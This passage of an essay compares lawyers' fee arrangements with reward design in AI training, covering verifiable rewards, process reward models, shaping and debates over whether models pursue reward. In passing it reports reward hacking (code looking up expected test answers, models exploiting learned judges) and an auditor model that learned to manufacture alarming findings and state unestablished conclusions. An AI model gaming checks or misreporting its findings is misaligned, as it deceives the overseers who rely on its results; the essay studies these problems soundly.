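Some states cap the percentage, but Engstrom and Holland-Stergar oppose caps because lawyers would turn away more clients with risky or low-value claims. In the Stanford Law School interview *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?*, Engstrom adds that children, the elderly and stay-at-home mothers would suffer most, since they have little lost income to claim. A cap also gives lawyers less reason to work on the cases they do accept. For a lawyer with a 20% share to break even, $3,000 worth of extra work would have to add $15,000 to the claim, compared with $9,000 for a lawyer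 with a one-third share.

Danzon estimates that halving the lawyer's percentage would reduce the expected recovery by about a quarter. Danzon and a colleague also estimated that fee caps in malpractice cases lowered the average settlement by 9% in 1976 and raised the proportion of claims dropped without payment from 43% to 48%. The evidence that fee caps keep people from finding a lawyer is weaker. Much of it comes from asking lawyers which cases they would accept. A later study by Danzon found no consistent effect on the number of claims, although it treated strict and lenient caps alike.

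Engstrom and Holland-Stergar instead propose requiring contingency lawyers to file a standard statement at the end of every case, like the ones lawyers in New York City already file, and publishing each firm's overall results. Clients could then see which firms leave people with the most money after fees. This would supply some of the information that Danzon's bidding requires.

### Paying appointed defenders by result

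American courts often appoint private lawyers for criminal defendants who cannot afford one. Sukhatme and Jenkins (2020), in *Pay to Play?*, argue that these lawyers have a financial incentive to take as many cases as they can and do as little as possible on each. They call this the incentive gap. The public pays the lawyers' fees, which do not rise when a defendant gets a better result.

The study covers 290,633 felony cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Judges there are elected, and they gave lawyers who had donated to their campaigns more than twice as many cases as other lawyers. One judge gave 1,974 cases over fourteen years to a lawyer who had donated $9,000. About 18.0% of charges handled by donors ended in a state prison sentence, compared with 16.5% for other lawyers. Controlling for the type of crime and the defendant's characteristics reduces the gap to less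 than one percentage point, and unmeasured differences between cases could explain the rest. The study shows that appointments can reward something other than good work, but it doesn't test payment by result.

Sukhatme and Jenkins propose contingency fees for appointed lawyers, along with caseload limits and more public defenders, and leave the details to a companion paper. The idea conflicts with the ban on contingent fees in criminal cases, but it need not create the plea-bargaining problem that the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose the fee rose with each year the sentence fell below the eight that the defendant in the earlier example risked at trial. The lawyer would then get credit for seven years with the one-year plea, but for an average of only 1.6 years with a trial that had a 20% chance of acquittal. The lawyer would therefore favour the plea, as most defendants would.

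It is hard to know whether eight is the right starting point. Danzon raises the same difficulty about lawyers who defend civil suits. Their contribution is the difference between the actual result and the result without them, but nobody can observe the result without them. Danzon suggests that this is why they charge by the hour. A court could compare each sentence with the average for similar charges, but an average doesn't account for the strength of the evidence against a particular defendant.

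### Rewards that a program can check

An AI developer has no such difficulty when a program can check the answer. Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training adjusts each attempt in proportion to the gap between its score and the average. It strengthens everything the model wrote in the right attempts with a weight of 0.75, and weakens everything in the wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. This also weakens any good steps in the failed attempts. But over thousands of problems, good steps appear more often in successful attempts, so training comes to favour them.

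*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero without first showing it worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and code that passed its tests, with a small additional reward for laying out the response correctly. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American high-school maths competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these habits.

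The team had also tried process reward models and given them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Labels from another model were not good enough, and people could not label steps at the necessary scale. They also objected that a model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, so developers have to keep retraining the judge, which takes computing power and complicates training. For similar reasons, they did not use a learned judge of final answers to train R1-Zero. Fixed rules were safer, although a model can exploit those too when the tests are incomplete.

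DeepSeek's researchers still thought process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, so the two teams' findings are compatible. However, DeepSeek's reasons come from one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

### Whether learning from results needs more data

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under a standard assumption about the data, learning from outcomes requires more examples than learning from judgments on every step by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This holds even though the final score of a failed solution doesn't show which step was at fault. The result concerns the number of examples, not the amount of computing. For a 50-step solution, a polynomial factor might be 50², or 2,500. An exponential factor such as 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion,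 would make learning from outcomes hopeless.

The assumption concerns which situations the training data cover. In a town where every walk passes 50 junctions, each with two exits, records of many random walks would probably include every exit from every junction many times, but almost certainly not the best complete route. The theorem requires only that any exit a good route would use appear reasonably often in the records, whichever way the walker reached that junction. Jia and colleagues show that learning from a single score at the end doesn't require records of whole routes, although researchers had thought it might. Different routes share junctions, so their total scores together contain enough information about the parts.

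Language models don't fit this picture well. A model's situation at any moment is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation later. Covering the later situations is therefore almost as hard as covering complete solutions. The theorem still holds, because learning from steps requires the same coverage, but both methods may need an impractical amount of data.

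The theorem also assumes that the goal is the total reward and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. So it gives no reason to expect sound reasoning when bad steps can lead to a right answer, as in the earlier maths attempt where two miscounts cancelled out. For developers who care only about the answer, the theorem removes one argument for paying people to label steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in current training methods.

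They also prove that developers can derive an ideal step reward from outcomes by measuring how much each step changes the chance of success. If a step raises a model's chance of reaching the right answer from 40% to 60%, it earns 0.2. MONA excludes step rewards of this kind.

### Learning to check steps from final answers

Developers may still want a model that judges steps, to find errors or to choose among answers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained one using only final answers. Their judge reads a maths problem and a proposed solution, reasons about it, marks every step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. It earns 1 point if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't, and nobody checks its marks for the steps.

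After training on just 3,200 solutions, the judge became much better at checking steps. On a test of finding the first mistake in flawed solutions and recognising sound ones, a small model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and the score of a version built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Another model, trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, scored 56.5, though it started from a different base. When human annotators checked the judge that scored 77.7, it had found the first mistake in 47 of 60 solutions and had also explained it correctly in 38 of them.

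Fan and colleagues give a mathematical account of when this should work. In simplified notation,

*S* ≥ *U* − *E* − *G*.

*S* is how much information about the steps the judge's reasoning must contain. *U* is the uncertainty about the verdict before the judge reasons, *E* is the uncertainty that comes from the judge's remaining errors, and *G* is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which steps were right. The judge must have learned something about the steps if the verdict is hard to guess, the judge usually gets it right, and sound steps nearly always mean a right answer.

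One base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at verdicts, but its step-checking peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect that it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding where. A version of the same model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both and kept its gains. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdicts stop improving and responses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

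Rewarding the first small model for judging other solutions improved its step-checking, but when Fan and colleagues rewarded it for solving problems, its step-checking score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The result supports outcome-based training of judges, but not the hope that a model rewarded for right answers will also learn to recognise bad steps.

### Results that come late or not at all

The gains were smaller when the judge assessed AI agents that searched for information or used software tools. Its accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if every step it took was reasonable. *G* in the inequality is large for such tasks. Fan and colleagues warn against treating the judge's step labels as the truth in high-stakes settings.

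A reward also covers only what someone can measure. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar report the complaint that contingency fees steer injury cases towards money, because a lawyer cannot take a third of a change in how a company operates. If a client mainly wants a dangerous product redesigned, the lawyer may have little reason to press for it.

DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge similar limits. They had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. For tasks such as writing, they could not build a reward reliable enough for long training, so they relied on examples prepared by people and kept the reinforcement learning short.

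## The case for fixed prices and mixed schemes

When hours are hard to check and results are hard to measure, a client can still agree on a price in advance for a defined piece of work. Lawyers and clients can also combine payment for hours with payment for results, hoping each will correct the other's faults. Developers have tried similar combinations when training AI systems.

### Fixed prices in Dutch legal auctions

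In November 2004, a Dutch network of legal advisers called XS2Justice began auctioning routine cases, such as employment disputes and debt collection, to small and medium-sized law firms. The clients were individuals and smaller companies. Each firm could bid an hourly rate, a fixed price, or a mixed fee, with a fixed price for a set number of hours and an hourly rate after that. The client saw each lawyer's price, years of experience and town, but not the lawyer's name.

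Economists analysed 86 of these auctions, with 283 bids, held up to December 2008. Lawyers mostly bid by the hour, but clients preferred fixed prices. When a client had only hourly and fixed-price bids to choose from, a fixed price always won. Fixed-price bids were still significantly more likely to win after the economists allowed for the size of the bid, the lawyer's experience and the distance to the lawyer's office. Mixed bids did no better than hourly ones in the main analysis.

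The economists had predicted this. Suppose one lawyer needs 10 hours for a case and another needs 30, and both charge €100 an hour. The client can't tell them apart, so he expects to pay either one about €2,000 on average. The quick lawyer can get the job by offering a fixed price of €1,500. Clients then suspect that anyone still bidding by the hour is slow, so the next-quickest lawyers have to offer fixed prices too, and eventually nobody can get work by bidding hourly.

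Outside the auctions, 87% of 319 sampled Dutch law offices advertised only hourly rates. The economists suggest that lawyers have more power over clients who can't easily compare offers, but they could not test this with their data. The clients' preference also fits Choi's account that people who cannot judge a bill avoid hourly fees.

In 2011 the economists asked 24 of the clients about the service to look for signs of skimped work. Nineteen were satisfied or very satisfied, four found it acceptable, and one, who had paid a fixed price, was unhappy. The economists found no significant link between satisfaction and the type of bid, but they could hardly have detected such a link with only one unhappy client. Clients may also fail to notice missing work. The evidence on preferences is better but still thin, because 30 auctions ended without a winner. It also comes from routine civil cases,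 and flat fees raise more serious worries about effort in criminal defence.

### Fees that mix hours and results

Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato (2023), in *Contingency Fee Conflicts*, call for a hybrid fee that reflects how hard the lawyer works, rewards a good result and still lets poor clients sue. Legal scholars had proposed formulas for such a fee long before. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, describe one that Kevin Clermont and John Currivan put forward in 1978. The lawyer receives nothing if the case fails. If it succeeds, the fee is

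*wh* + *s*(*R* − *wh*),

where *wh* is again the value of the lawyer's time, *R* is the money recovered and *s* is a small share. The lawyer recovers the value of the time and takes a percentage of whatever is left.

Take the earlier $6,000 claim, with the lawyer's hour worth $75 and *s* at 10%. Settling after 20 hours would earn the lawyer $1,950, a surplus of $450 over the value of the time. Working another 40 hours to recover $12,000 would raise the fee to $5,250 and the surplus to $750, so the lawyer would continue. If the extra work raised the recovery only to $8,000, the surplus would fall to $350 and the lawyer would settle. Both decisions are right, because the lawyer's surplus is always a tenth of the case's total value after costs.

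The formula works this well only when success is certain. Suppose the $12,000 is an average, and a trial brings $24,000 half the time and nothing the other half. The lawyer would receive $6,450 after a win, or $3,225 on average. That is only $1,275 more than the fee for settling, for 40 hours of work worth $3,000. A lawyer on an ordinary one-third share would also settle, but would lose less by going to trial, because the trial would bring in an extra $2,000 on average. The formula therefore does worse than a contingency fee in this example. Clermont and Currivan recognised the problem of uncertainty but thought their fee still substantially improved on the usual ones.

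Polinsky and Rubinfeld's own scheme removes the problem by paying for part of the lawyer's time even when the case is lost. A lawyer who receives 37.5% of the recovery also bears 37.5% of the cost of the work. A third party, which they call an administrator, pays for the other 62.5% of the hours. The lawyer pays the administrator an up-front fee for the case, and the client never owes anything. Leaving aside the up-front fee, the lawyer's surplus is

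*s*(*R* − *wh*),

whether *R* turns out to be large or zero. The lawyer in effect owns a fixed share of the case, including its costs.

The following table shows the lawyer's surplus, which is what the lawyer would earn minus the value of the time spent, assuming the recovery is certain. A lawyer who cares only about money continues the case when the surplus from continuing is higher than the surplus from settling.

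| Fee | Settle for $6,000 | Go on and recover $12,000 | Go on and recover $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, $100 | $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Contingency, one third | $500 | −$500 | −$1,833 |
| Clermont and Currivan, 10% | $450 | $750 | $350 |
| Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 37.5%, before the up-front fee | $1,688 | $2,813 | $1,313 |

If lawyers compete for the case, they will bid the up-front fee up to about $2,813, which is what the administrator has to pay towards 60 hours of work. The administrator therefore breaks even, the lawyer earns $75 an hour, and the client keeps $7,500. Danzon's client received the same amount from a lawyer who kept a promise to go to trial, but that lawyer could have gained by breaking it. Under this scheme, the lawyer has already paid for the case and would lose $1,125 by settling early.

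In an example from Polinsky and Rubinfeld, more work improves the odds of winning a $60,000 award. The lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour, and the chance of winning is 40% with 30 hours of work and 70% with 60. On an ordinary 25% contingency fee, the lawyer breaks even on average after 30 hours and loses $1,500 after 60. Under their scheme, the same 25% share yields an average surplus of $4,500 after 30 hours and $7,500 after 60, before the up-front fee, so the lawyer works 60 hours.

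The drawback is that someone once again has to check the lawyer's hours. In the $6,000 example, each invented hour would earn the lawyer about $47. Polinsky and Rubinfeld reply that an administrator would see many cases, learn how long each kind usually takes, audit suspicious bills and refuse to work with lawyers who cheat. This would give an injury client something like the expert legal department that, according to Choi, makes hourly billing workable for large companies.

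Klement and Neeman (2004), in *Incentive Structures for Class Action Lawyers*, consider how a court should pay a lawyer who gets nothing if the case is lost. Under the lodestar method, the court can apply a multiplier to the hourly rate to make up for that risk. A lawyer with a 50% chance of winning needs double the usual rate to break even. But the lawyer knows the odds better than the judge, and can earn more by making a strong case look weak. Klement and Neeman propose a multiplier that falls as the hours increase.

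Suppose the $6,000 claim belongs to a class and must go to trial. The judgment after a win would be $8,000 with 20 hours of work or $16,000 with 60. The lawyer knows whether the chance of winning is 75% or 50%, and the court thinks each is equally likely. With a constant multiplier of 2, the lawyer earns $150 an hour after a win. The lawyer therefore expects $112.50 an hour in the strong case and $75 in the weak one, and will work the 60 hours in either. The class keeps an average of $5,250 in the strong case and $3,500 in the weak one.

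Now suppose the court pays $150 for each of the first 20 hours and $105 for each hour after that. The lawyer with the strong case still expects about $79 for a later hour and carries on. The lawyer with the weak case expects only $52.50 and stops at 20 hours. The class now keeps $6,600 in the strong case and $2,500 in the weak one, which is better on average. The court never has to ask about the odds, because the lawyer reveals them by stopping or continuing. The drawback is that the lawyer with the weak case skips 40 hours of work that would have added $4,000 to the case's average value and cost only $3,000. Klement and Neeman prove that the best schedule always has a falling rate, and that some underwork on weaker cases and some overpayment on stronger ones are unavoidable.

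If the court can't observe hours, it can sometimes do equally well by letting the lawyer choose from a menu. Each option combines a percentage with a threshold below which the lawyer earns nothing, and higher percentages come with higher thresholds. Lawyers with strong cases choose the high percentages. Klement and Neeman warn that a fixed threshold may encourage lawyers to take risks. Their model also doesn't account for anything the lawyer learns about the odds as the case proceeds.

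Few of these designs have been tried. According to Klement and Neeman, courts in practice used a constant multiplier. One court tried a scheme similar to their menu in a 2000 class action against the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's. Lawyers competed for the case by naming a threshold, and the winner's fee was 25% of any recovery above it. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's administrator was only a proposal. In 2023, Calandrillo and colleagues were still discussing a contingent fee that combines hours and a percentage as a possible reform, which suggests that Clermont and Currivan's formula never became common either.

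*How Litigation Finance Strengthens the Attorney-Client Relationship* (2023) argues that deals in which outside investors fund lawsuits contain hybrid fee formulas, which probably align the interests of lawyer and client better than a pure hourly or contingent fee. Another mixture, used in some countries, is the conditional fee, a marked-up price that the client owes only after a win. *Conditional Fees and Litigation* points out that conditional fees could reduce access to justice if spending on trials rises enough. The case for mixed fees rests mainly on models in which lawyers respond only to money.

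### Rewarding an answer that meets a written standard

In AI training, the nearest equivalent to a flat fee is probably a reward based on a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. For a summary of a lease, a developer might give 3 points for the correct rent, 3 for the date the tenant can leave and 4 for a warning about an unusual repair clause. A judge, often another AI model, decides which items the summary satisfies. A summary that gets the rent and the date right but misses the clause earns 6 points out of 10, regardless of how the model produced it.

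This is outcome-based supervision with partial credit. It doesn't need a single correct answer, so developers can use it for writing and other tasks that a simple verifier can't score. But the model gets no credit for useful points missing from the list, and it may learn to mention the repair clause in words that satisfy the judge without explaining the danger to the tenant. Fixed prices for legal work have a similar limit. They suit routine jobs best, because the buyer can specify in advance what the work should include.

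### Adding step scores to final answers

The simplest way to combine process-based and outcome-based supervision is a weighted average. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on grade-school maths problems with the reward

*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*O*.

*P* is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that are much too long. *O* is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight *λ* sets how much the steps count. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and examined the reasoning more closely on 45 of them.

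| Training reward | Right answers | Solutions with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Palandye and colleagues conclude that rewarding steps improves both accuracy and reasoning. Their figures support the claim about accuracy but contradict the one about reasoning, because the model trained only on steps produced the longest and least sound solutions. Compared with that model, the mixture with 90% of the weight on steps lost less than three percentage points of accuracy and had far better reasoning.

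These results come from one training run for each reward, so chance could explain some of the differences, including the surprisingly poor result with 10% of the weight on steps. The untrained model also had to answer without showing its reasoning, which makes the gain from training look larger. The step reward had an unusual advantage because it relied on complete reference solutions. The last calculation in these solutions normally gives the final answer, so even the "steps only" reward included a check on the result.

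*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when the verifier gives the model nothing to learn from. The common training method compares each attempt at a problem with the average score, so the model learns nothing from the reward if every attempt fails. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 45.6% of the problems in one standard set before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the set.

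VeriGate uses only the verifier's result when some attempts succeed and others fail. When all of them fail, a process reward model scores their steps, and each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose one failed attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first attempt, and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second, with an average of about 0.73. Training strengthens the steps with totals above the average and weakens the others, so it strengthens the opening step of both attempts and the second step of the first attempt.

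Keeping the verifier in control made a large difference. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model on step scores alone, multiplied together for each solution, it solved only 31% of a set of grade-school problems. It solved 71% after training with the verifier alone and 72% with VeriGate. The model trained on step scores alone had learned to write solutions that its scorer overrated. On a set of hard problems, that scorer gave its solutions an average of 0.51, while an independent scorer gave them 0.03. For VeriGate, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Each model answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

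The benefit over using the verifier alone is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12%, or about 1.6 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model across six tests. More than two-thirds of the 12% figure comes from a 30-question competition on which the model went from two right answers to three. VeriGate could also encourage padding on problems where every attempt fails, because extra steps that score well increase the totals of the steps before them.

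Clermont and Currivan's fee pays for work only after success, to spare losing clients a bill. VeriGate does the opposite and rewards work only after failure, because Agrawal and colleagues wanted the model to learn something from problems it could not yet solve.

### Step rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A developer who adds step rewards may end up changing which behaviour earns the most. A method called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, use it in training AI agents. The developer gives each situation a progress score, Φ, and replaces the ordinary reward *r*ₜ at step *t* with

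*r*ₜ + *β*Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ.

Φₜ is the progress score before the step and Φₜ₊₁ is the score after it. The discount *β* reduces the weight of later rewards and is 1 if they count in full. The score after the final step must be zero, so the agent loses any credit it has built up.

Suppose a task has three steps, *β* is 1, and the only ordinary reward is 1 point for a right answer at the end. One attempt makes steady progress and succeeds, while another looks better at first but fails.

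| | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Progress score before each step | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.95 |
| Reward for step 1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Reward for step 2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 |
| Reward for step 3 | 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 + 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Without shaping, the totals would have been 1 and 0. Shaping lowers both by 0.2, the progress score at the start. Every later progress score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Any other attempt from the same starting point would also lose 0.2, so the ranking of attempts would stay the same even if the progress scores were badly wrong. Shaping resembles an advance on a contingency fee that a lawyer must repay after losing.

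The cancellation depends on crediting each step with later rewards. If training used only the first step's reward, it would favour the attempt that failed. MONA removes credit for later rewards, so a developer could not rely on shaping to keep a MONA agent focused on the final result.

Wu and colleagues also give a general condition for step rewards. At every point in a task, any action that maximises the total step reward from then on must also maximise the final outcome. The two rewards can differ in value, but a bad action must not tie with a good one for the highest total step reward, because the agent may choose it.

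The condition nearly restates the goal, but it implies a useful margin for error. Suppose the best next action gives an 80% chance of success and every other action gives at most 60%. If each action's step reward differs from its true chance of success by less than 10 percentage points, the best action still gets the highest reward. A developer would need to know a lot about the true chances to check that the rewards are this accurate.

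The researchers tested the condition on a task small enough for them to calculate the best behaviour exactly. An agent had to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it could consult tools for a fee, and each tool gave an uncertain clue. Small models trained on the final outcome behaved much like the ideal planner. Those trained on the immediate progress from each clue behaved more like a short-sighted rule that considers only the value of the next clue. A shaped reward also scored every step, but it kept the models close to the ideal planner.

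Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each action received for later progress, from none to full credit. The models switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the ideal planner when later progress counted for between 50% and 70% of its full value. The step rewards stopped violating the condition on the test cases only when later progress counted for between 90% and 95%. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and immediate step rewards when it read tool descriptions in ordinary English.

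Wu and colleagues wrote the scoring rules for these tasks by hand, and they caution that the results don't show what happens with arbitrary errors or learned judges. Their condition also treats the outcome reward as the goal, so shaping would not prevent solutions like the date function described earlier, which passes its four tests by looking up the answers.

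## The case that lawyers' pay says little about AI

Polinsky and Rubinfeld's fee and Klement and Neeman's falling hourly rate both rely on a lawyer who reads the terms, works out what each choice would earn, and picks the most profitable one. An AI model in training need not do any of this, so a sceptic can argue that AI developers have little to learn from the legal evidence. Pay differs from reward in several ways, each of which rules out different lessons.

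### Anticipating pay

When a law firm adopts flat fees, its lawyers can change how they work before any client has paid one, because they know how they will be paid. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, only strengthens what contributed to attempts that have already scored well, and it can do this even if the model has no information about the score.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, worked out the consequences in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Many people expected a capable enough system trained with rewards to end up wanting reward. Turner calls such a system a "reward optimizer", meaning one that would reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

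Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce a system that works for reward as a lawyer works for a fee, because training strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot was recognising rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens those habits. The robot might later learn what the button does. But its plans to press the button have never led to a reward, so on Turner's view training has not made the robot inclined to press it.

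Turner later limited the claim to methods that adjust a model directly according to the scores of its attempts, including the usual methods for language models. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes the dispute. A game-playing program that searches ahead for high-scoring positions, for instance, is optimizing for its score. Turner doesn't deny that models hack rewards. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution, which is different from wanting reward for its own sake.

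A model that cannot anticipate a reward has to try the rewarded behaviour by chance before it can learn from the reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small experiments in which a familiar key usually works but the agent sometimes does better to switch to a hammer. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the text the models first learned from, nine out of ten runs in one setting learned to use the hammer when it was the better choice. When the switch was rare enough in that text, training on outcomes entrenched the models' use of the key, and they did worse than they had without that training. A lawyer who had never used the hammer would only need to hear that using it was rewarded. But models can generalise from what they have tried. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet its chance of switching there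 rose by 93 percentage points.

A model in training doesn't choose its reward and usually can't refuse a task, so lessons that depend on lawyers choosing their terms don't apply to it. Danzon's lawyers bid for cases, Klement and Neeman's lawyers pick their terms from a menu, and Choi's flat-fee lawyers accept only inexpensive lawsuits.

### No rent and no other clients

Economists usually assume that an agent weighs pay against effort. In a simple version, a lawyer chooses the effort that maximises

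E[*u*(pay)] − *c*(effort),

and takes the case only if this is at least as good as what other work offers. E means the average over possible results, *u* is how much the lawyer values a sum of money, and *c* is the burden of the work. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, which makes them averse to risk. A coin toss for $5,000 is worth $2,500 on average, but a lawyer with rent to pay may prefer a certain $2,000.

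A lawyer's aversion to risk, dislike of extra effort and option of taking other work have no natural counterparts in training. If one habit always scores 2 points and another scores 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, the second averages 2.5, and training will tend to favour it despite the risk. The model doesn't get tired or have other clients who would pay more. An AI company that charges customers by the token has bills to pay, but the customers' money goes to the company, not the model.

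Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare human contracts and AI rewards in detail, though their examples are teachers and mechanics rather than lawyers. A seemingly critical difference, in their view, is that human agents have their own goals and need a reason to put the principal's first. A developer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the developer and the system share it. But the reward the developer writes down may differ from what the developer wants, and the system will then act as if it had interests of its own.

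Much of the legal evidence depends on leisure, outside work and risk aversion, so it has little bearing on how a developer should train a model that lacks them. The lawyer in the worked example settled early because of other clients, and Danzon's malpractice plaintiff needed a contingency fee because of the risk of losing.

Risk aversion may return in another form, however. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of one AI agent, which people keep or discard depending on how it behaves. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and any that take the unrewarded action leave no successors. Suppose people reward action A 70% of the time and action B otherwise, and that survivors of either kind leave equally many copies. If a share *f* of the copies takes action A, long-run growth depends on

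0.7 log *f* + 0.3 log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.7. A population that always takes action A does better in most generations, but dies out the first time people reward B. Selection therefore favours hedging, though no copy fears anything. This applies when developers keep or scrap whole versions of a model. A single training run averages over many separate attempts, so the sceptic's point mostly holds there.

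### Keeping the whole gain

Economists have long known that selling the project to the agent removes the conflict between principal and agent. In the worked example, a lawyer could buy the injury claim for $7,500. Going to trial would then cover the price and the lawyer's time, while settling for $6,000 would lose money. The lawyer makes the right decision because the lawyer keeps every extra dollar recovered and bears the cost of every extra hour worked.

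As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, selling the whole claim to the agent requires an agent who doesn't mind risk and can afford the price. Few lawyers could buy all their clients' claims. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's scheme was a partial sale that gave the lawyer 37.5% of the case. A developer, however, can credit a model with 100% of a result's value without giving anything up.

The choice between giving a lawyer a third of the money recovered and giving half also has no equivalent in AI training. The common training method compares each attempt with the average, so doubling every reward only doubles the size of each adjustment, and some versions of the method remove even that effect. The evidence on fee caps and on the underwork caused by a one-third share is therefore almost no help in deciding how large a reward should be.

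A developer can credit a model with the whole value of a result, without having to divide the gain, but must still measure that value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network might reward its photo-tagging system for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags. Google's tagging system had labelled Black people as gorillas, and they think this probably hurt the company on all those measures. The suggestion is sensible, but nobody could detect the effect of one ordinary tag on a year's revenue.

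### No licence to lose

Lawyers can be disbarred, sued, fired or shamed for conduct that their fee agreements don't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box moved across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because courts, employers and the worker's own sense of guilt discourage breaking it even though the contract doesn't. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

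The reassuring lessons from law do not carry over to AI, because a model has no career that bad work could damage. Choi's client can correct an inflated bill because the firm wants more business, and Danzon's lawyers protect their reputations by keeping their promises. Every study of real lawyers measured the effect of a fee on people who also had licences and consciences. Without those restraints, the same incentive might distort behaviour more, so this difference weakens the comparison but does not make the legal evidence less worrying.

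Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers could solve this by writing a community's values into a machine. The right thing to do about the vase depends on whether the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, or whether the vase is sacred to the patients. They conclude that an AI system will need a way to consult outside norms, as the worker does. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, but a model can still break a norm it has learned.

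A model also gets far more practice than a lawyer. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes what is mostly a toy project, in which a small model made 16 attempts at each of 2,400 prompts, or 38,400 attempts in one run. The appointed lawyer in Harris County who received 1,974 cases over fourteen years would need about 270 years to handle that many at the same rate. If a flaw in the payment rule showed up by chance once in 1,000 attempts, that lawyer would come across it about once every seven years and might not notice. A model would come across it about 38 times in the toy run, even before training made it more common.

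Legal evidence is a poor guide to how quickly a model will find a flaw in its reward, because a model gets more practice than a lawyer does. Lawyers may keep their habits for years under a badly designed fee because few of them ever test how far they can exploit it.

### Selection without a motive

The sceptic is right that a model doesn't need to want anything, but it may still behave like someone who does. Training can give a model the same profitable habit that a lawyer might adopt on purpose, by reinforcing the attempts that contained it.

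Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(success, trait) ÷ average success.

Cov, the covariance, measures how much success and the trait vary together. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, five in a confident tone and five in a hesitant one, and four of the confident attempts and two of the hesitant ones are right. If only the right attempts shape the next round, the confident share rises from 50% to 67% (four out of six), even though tone was not scored. The equation gives the same answer, since the covariance is 0.1 and the average success is 0.6, and dividing the first by the second gives a rise of about 17 percentage points. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction.

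*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrelated trait spread when the researchers made it more common among the good actions, and declined when they made it more common among the bad ones. If no available action had the trait, it could neither spread nor decline.

Measuring the wrong thing can have larger effects. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by a pass-or-fail check on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A human investigator paid for each finding might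 do the same.

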